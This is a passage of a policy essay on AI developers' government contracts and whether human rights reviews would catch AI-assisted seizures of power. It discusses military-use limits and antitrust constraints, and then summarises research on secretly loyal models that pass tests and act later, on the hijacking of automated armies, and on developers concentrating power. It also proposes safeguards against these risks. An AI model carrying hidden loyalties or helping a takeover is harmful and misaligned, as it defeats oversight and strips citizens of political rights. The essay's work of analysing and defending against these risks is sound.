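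To address the concern about dependability, a developer could promise that its limits won't change during the contract, that it will test each new version against an agreed set of military tasks, and that it won't interrupt an operation under way. Representatives of both sides with security clearances could settle disputes about what the terms mean in advance. For air defence, the parties could write an exception for shooting down incoming missiles and keep the prohibition on attacking people. An army can plan around a limit like that as it does around a vehicle's range. With these terms in place, the department could object only to having any limit at all, and it could then reasonably choose another supplier.

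### Could developers act together?

Hegseth's position was strong partly because he could replace Anthropic. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, his threat to go elsewhere would have been empty. The GNI was founded on a similar idea, that a government can bully one company more easily than a group with common rules.

Some joint action did take place. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Trade associations, retired officers and civil liberties groups also filed in support, and Microsoft filed a brief in San Francisco. IHRB points out that Microsoft had its own interest in the case, because it builds Anthropic's products into what it sells to the military. Self-interest may make such alliances last longer, because every contractor has some reason to oppose a rule that lets the government blacklist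 a supplier over a contract term.

American antitrust law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, in court or in Congress. It is much stricter about agreements on whom they will supply and on what terms. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city government paid them more, even though the lawyers said they had a good cause. In 1978 the Court had rejected engineers' claim that public safety justified their ban on competitive bidding. Developers who jointly refused to supply models for mass surveillance would not be seeking more money, which brings them somewhat closer to the civil rights boycott that the Court protected as political expression in 1982. But they would still be competitors agreeing to restrict what a customer can buy, and the government that wanted the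 models would also decide whether to prosecute. Few company lawyers would approve such an agreement on the strength of the 1982 case.

Developers have safer options, similar to what the GNI already does. They could agree on a common procedure for handling requests to loosen a limit, and on outside assessment of whether each company followed it, without agreeing on how to answer those requests. Each company would still decide alone whether to sell, and should not discuss a live bid with its rivals or ask what they plan to refuse. A non-profit could publish model contract clauses that any developer may adopt or ignore, though even this becomes risky if companies promise each other to insist on them.

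Congress could go further by exempting agreements on a few specified uses from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements, but only those the government sponsors, so a joint refusal to supply the government would be very unlikely to qualify. An exemption would also revive the democratic objection in a stronger form, because developers acting together could deny the military a capability. Congress could meet that objection by writing the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Developers that refused those uses would then be following the law rather than overruling an elected government, and none would have to refuse alone.

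## Would a human rights review detect help with an illegitimate seizure of power?

Much of the argument for letting an elected government decide how to use AI depends on voters being able to remove that government and courts being able to overrule it. A leader could use a developer's model to take away both powers. Before selling to a government, a developer needs to know whether its human rights review would detect this danger.

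### Taking power with fewer helpers

Leaders who seize power illegally have always needed help from people who could refuse, stall or warn somebody, such as the soldiers who surround the parliament and the officials who pay them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle even in an established democracy.

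They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, so that it passes an army's tests and acts for him later. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public or attack computer networks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyberattack on an automated army could let the attacker take control of its weapons as well as disable them.

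Dictators have a particular reason to want such systems. Generals who are good at winning wars are also good at staging coups, so dictators tend to promote loyal but mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. According to Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, AI offers them the option of monitoring subordinates more closely, for instance with software that flags changes in an official's spending or meetings, or of replacing them.

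Gunitsky doubts this will go smoothly. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also think AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One likely problem is that a leader who replaces his officials with AI will depend on whoever maintains the software. But he may need to replace only the officials most likely to refuse him, so the danger doesn't require a fully automated dictatorship.

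An illegitimate seizure of power may not require a coup. In a scenario from Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Americans keep voting, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. But a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure rests largely on gut estimates and deserves little weight, but the comparison between routes is more useful. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly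 because the company's own government could notice and stop it. If that is roughly right, a developer's review of its government contracts is a sensible place to look for the danger.

### Safeguards for government use

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write a rule against assisting coups into both their government contracts and the specifications that guide their models' training. Independent groups would test whether the models follow it. Developers would also inspect their models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and keep security tight enough to stop even senior executives from using a model without safeguards. They would share their most capable systems with several independent bodies, so that no small group had exclusive access. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a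 coup.

The contract term would do little by itself, because a developer could hardly enforce it in court against a leader who had already taken over the courts. A model trained to refuse could act sooner, even on a classified network that the developer can't see. But it would have to recognise that a task was part of a coup, and much of a coup consists of ordinary tasks such as paying invoices and scheduling shifts.

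An American developer also has a legal problem, because the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's practice of training Claude to refuse some tasks as a reason to treat the company as a supply chain risk. A developer would be safer if the government openly agreed to the coup rule, and a government that isn't planning a coup should find that easy. An "any lawful use" clause already formally excludes an illegal coup, but people who stage coups usually claim to be acting lawfully.

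### The rights that protect against it

Article 25 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives, and to vote and be elected in "genuine periodic elections". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996) explains what states must do to respect these rights, and connects them to free expression, assembly and association. The right to a fair trial also matters here because a leader who controls the courts can jail his opponents.

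| Right | How it limits a leader | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Public affairs and elections (Article 25) | Elected representatives hold real power, use only the powers the constitution gives them, and respect election results. | Could the agency use the model to manipulate voters or to govern without the legislature? |
| Expression (Article 19) | Journalists can report and criticise without censorship. | Will the agency use the model to find or suppress critical reporting? |
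| Assembly (Article 21) | People can protest peacefully. | Will police use the model to stop protests before they start? |
| Association (Article 22) | Parties, unions and campaign groups can organise. | Will the model map who belongs to the opposition? |
| Fair trial (Article 14) | Independent judges decide whether the government's opponents go to prison. | Can the government use the model to choose the judge or draft the verdict? |

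A competent reviewer asking these questions would catch the blatant cases. Suppose a president's office wants a model to count votes and won't let anyone inspect the count. The Committee calls for an independent electoral authority, counting in front of the candidates or their agents, and outside scrutiny, so the developer can refuse without guessing what the president intends. The developer can also refuse a ministry that wants to send each of 3 million undecided voters a different false story about the opposition, since the Committee says voters must be free from "manipulative interference". A company that followed only the Global Network Initiative's rules would have a narrower test, because those rules cover expression and privacy.

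Article 25 protects only citizens, so foreign residents have to rely on the other rights in the table. Article 4 of the Covenant also lets a state suspend many rights, including all five in the table, during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only to the extent that the situation strictly requires. A few rights are exempt, including the right to life and freedom from torture. A leader who wants more power therefore has a reason to proclaim an emergency, and developers should review their contracts with a state as soon as it proclaims one.

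### Why irremediability puts it near the top

A seizure of power would count as severe because of its gravity and reach, even if it were easy to undo. In a country of 40 million citizens, all would lose the power to change their government, and some would be jailed or killed.

The main reason to rank an illegitimate seizure of power above other grave harms is its irremediability. When police jail a journalist unlawfully, a court may free her, a newspaper may take up her case, or voters may elect a government that pardons and compensates her. A leader who controls the courts, the press and the elections has removed these remedies for her and for everyone he harms afterwards, which makes the other harms in a reviewer's table harder to undo too.

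The harm from an AI-assisted seizure of power might not be permanent, since dictatorships do fall, often because soldiers stop obeying or workers stop working. But AI could weaken both of these checks. A leader with automated forces has fewer soldiers who might defect, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could displace workers and leave most people with much less economic and political power. If sceptics of automated repression are right, an AI-assisted seizure would resemble an ordinary dictatorship, which is still bad enough to rank near the top of the list of harms.

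A reviewer can't weigh this risk by multiplying the number of people affected by the likelihood, because nobody can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance. If one contract raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship in that country by 1 in 10,000, the reviewer would count an expected 4,000 citizens losing their political rights, against 20 detained critics a year in the interior ministry example. If the contract raised the chance by 1 in 10 million, the expected number would be four.

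A reviewer can usefully ask whether the contract could plausibly help someone seize power illegitimately. Systems deserve a closer look if they control the use of force, affect elections or public information, or replace officials who could have refused an order. A model that translates museum labels does none of these, so the reviewer doesn't need to examine this risk further.

### Five contracts that each pass

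The last kind of system is the easiest to miss. Suppose that five agencies of one government, in a country with fair elections and independent courts, buy the same developer's model over two years. A different team reviews each sale, finds a real risk and fixes it.

| Agency and use | What the reviewers find and fix | What the agency's officials could previously do |
|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry: drafts opinions on whether government orders are legal | Errors. A lawyer must approve each opinion. | Declare an order unlawful |
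| Finance ministry: checks and releases payments | Late pensions. An official approves large payments and handles complaints. | Refuse to spend money that parliament had not voted |
| Civil service agency: recommends promotions and transfers | Bias against women and minorities. An official approves each decision, and auditors test the results yearly. | Protect colleagues who objected to an order |
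| National police: plans shifts and deployments | Too many patrols in poor districts. A cap applies, and a commander approves each plan. | Refuse to send officers |
| National archive: decides which government records to release | Leaks of personal data. An archivist approves each release. | Give the order to journalists and parliament |

All five systems do some good, such as paying pensioners faster and reducing nepotism in promotions. The reviewers also keep a human in each process, which looks like a sound precaution in each review.

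Then the president loses an election and decides to stay in office. He wants 4,000 police officers around the parliament and money for them that parliament has refused to approve. Before the sales, his order would have passed through about 60 officials, 12 in each of five agencies. If each had a 5 percent chance of refusing or raising the alarm, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody did so would be about 5 percent. With one official left in each agency, that chance is 77 percent.

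Real officials don't decide independently, because both fear and courage spread through an office. The president can also choose the five who remain, and he would choose people less likely than average to refuse. If each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the order goes through 95 percent of the time.

The models might not stop him either. The finance ministry's model receives a payment request with a legal opinion attached. The justice ministry's model wrote that opinion from a false account of the facts, and the police model receives only a request to send 4,000 officers to an address. A model that would refuse to "help with a coup" could do all of these tasks, because each copy has as little information about the whole plan as the team that approved it.

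Each review met its own standards. Ruggie wanted companies to identify specific effects on specific people, and the reviewers did that for pensioners, women and residents of poor districts. The officials who lost their jobs were the only people who might have pointed to the larger problem, but the reviewers would have seen those job losses as a matter for the trade unions.

Gunitsky's distinction between monitoring officials and replacing them helps to show what a human rights review can miss. If the president had bought software to watch 60 officials, a reviewer would have identified 60 people whose right to privacy was affected. He replaced them instead, which removed their check on his power and left almost nobody whose rights the reviewer would think to examine.

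### Before there is a victim, and after the government changes

A similar problem arises when a state acquires a capability before using it. An army might buy software that lets one commander direct 5,000 armed drones, officially to defend a border. Nobody has been hurt, and the people at risk are the whole population, at some unknown date. The Guiding Principles cover potential harm, so a reviewer would have grounds to object. But a reviewer who also has a case involving a named group of detainees will probably give it priority over a hypothetical coup.

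The government may also be lawful when it signs. A developer might check the courts, find that they often rule against ministers, and approve a ten-year contract. Six years later, a new president could replace the judges and rewrite the election law, perhaps using a large majority that he won fairly. By then the developer may have installed the model on machines it can't access. Telenor's assessments in Myanmar failed in much the same way, because they left out the possibility of a return to full military rule.

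A developer can't predict which governments will try to seize power illegitimately, but it can ask what its system would allow a government customer to do if that customer tried. It can also write the contract so that the review reopens after events such as a postponed election, the removal of judges or the government's refusal to obey a court.

### When the developer gathers the power

A sales review starts with a customer, so there is no obvious place to start when the danger is the developer itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies use internally, warns that developers could acquire capabilities normally associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states face. Power could also shift to a company by accident if governments came to depend on its AI for critical operations.

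The five contracts would create that dependence. The developer could halt the country's payments and police deployments in an afternoon. The ability to switch the model off protects journalists from an abusive ministry, but it also lets the developer's chief executive threaten an elected government.

*The Coup That Arrived Early*, a forum post, applies the Forethought report to Glasswing, a small coalition of organisations that controls access to powerful AI capabilities. The post describes the coalition's intentions as apparently genuine but argues that exclusive access still concentrates power. There can be good reasons to restrict a dangerous model, and releasing it to everyone could be worse, but somebody outside the group should be able to see who has access and what they do with it.

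Under the Guiding Principles, a developer that used its own models to seize power would clearly be causing the harm, but that classification would help no one if the head of human rights reported to the person responsible. Engineers would have to look for any secret loyalty trained into a model, since a rights review's interviews and country reports would not reveal it.

### Reviewing a state's contracts together

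The most direct remedy for the five-contract problem is to review the contracts as a group. Impact assessment has precedents for this. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Analysing Impacts* includes cumulative impacts among those a company should consider, and environmental assessors have long recognised that several projects on one river can do more damage together than any does alone. In AI, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) points out that risks to individuals can add up to large-scale or catastrophic ones, and recommends that developers examine human rights harms and catastrophic risks as part of the same process.

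The reviewers would need a method for combining the findings of five reports. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the probability that someone can get his way despite resistance. Reviewers could apply this idea once a year by choosing a few plainly unlawful orders, following each through all the agencies that use the model, and counting the people outside the leader's control who could still stop it.

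In the example, they would find almost none, but some of the repairs are easy. The finance ministry's model could check every payment against a register that parliament keeps. The justice ministry could send its legal opinions to a parliamentary committee. Any change to the police model's instructions could require approval from a judge as well as the president's office. Parliament and the court could then each stop the order, which matters more than restoring all 60 jobs.

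A government can avoid a joint review by buying from five developers. The Forethought report recommends using several suppliers, which makes it harder for one secretly loyal model to control an army, but it also prevents any supplier from seeing the whole system. A developer can ask each agency what other AI it uses, but may not get a true answer. A parliament's auditors could compile a full list of the AI in use, and the developer could refuse to sell unless those auditors are allowed to see its contract.

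### Asking who can still say no

In a joint review, the developer should learn which checks are gone and also whether the remaining ones work. Many country ratings are too general for this, since a state can score well overall while one of its security agencies is accountable to nobody. Reviewers could ask whether the agency obeyed the last court ruling against it, whether legislators can see its logs, and whether a newspaper has published criticism of it without losing its licence. A local lawyer could answer these questions in a few days.

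The developer can sometimes strengthen the checks. In her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. If the finance ministry uses a model to process 2 million payments, parliament's six auditors can't check them by hand. The developer could offer the auditors the same model at the same time, at little cost. This would also make parliament depend on the developer, so it is a weak protection if the developer itself seeks power.

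Protection against those ambitions has to come from outside the company. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, each company's board is responsible for its own audits, and no government body would receive the results or be able to punish a breach. A board might restrain a reckless chief executive, but it would be a poor check on a plan they shared.

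An outside reviewer should examine who can use the strongest models without safeguards, whether one person can change a model's training unnoticed, and what the company uses its computing power for. If the findings go only to the president's office, the review would fail in nonplus's scenario, where a head of government teams up with the company. Sending them to a legislative committee and an independent regulator as well would make them harder to suppress, though it would reduce secrecy.

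### Does this turn companies into judges of governments?

These additions would involve developers in politics more than a question about wrongful arrests does. The officials whom the five contracts replaced were unelected. An honest president with a clear mandate might see them as an obstructive bureaucracy, and voters might agree. A developer that refused to automate their jobs would then be protecting civil servants from democratic control. Its staff may also be quicker to see a threat to the constitution when they dislike the party in power.

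Published standards leave less room for this kind of bias. The Carter Center, which works on elections and democracy, finds that international law already guarantees the separation of powers, accountability and the rule of law, often in more detail than people assume. Election observers use these standards, and guidance from EODS, an EU election observation project, matches Article 25 and the Committee's comments to the areas they assess. A developer that suspends a contract because a president ignored an election result can cite a rule that it didn't write, and the president's supporters can check whether the facts fit it.

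The standards also allow legitimate differences between political systems. General Comment 25 applies to whatever form of government a country has and doesn't require a particular electoral system. A reviewer therefore can't fault a country for having a prime minister who normally controls parliament, as happens in many democracies.

They help less with a case like the five contracts. The Committee says that secure tenure should keep public servants free from political pressure, which would count against a president who fired his critics. It doesn't say how many officials a finance ministry needs, or when a government has automated too much. The developer would still have to use its judgement, but it can judge the system without ruling on the government's legitimacy. For example, it could decline to let any single office change the instructions for both payments and police, and apply that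 rule to every state, including its own.
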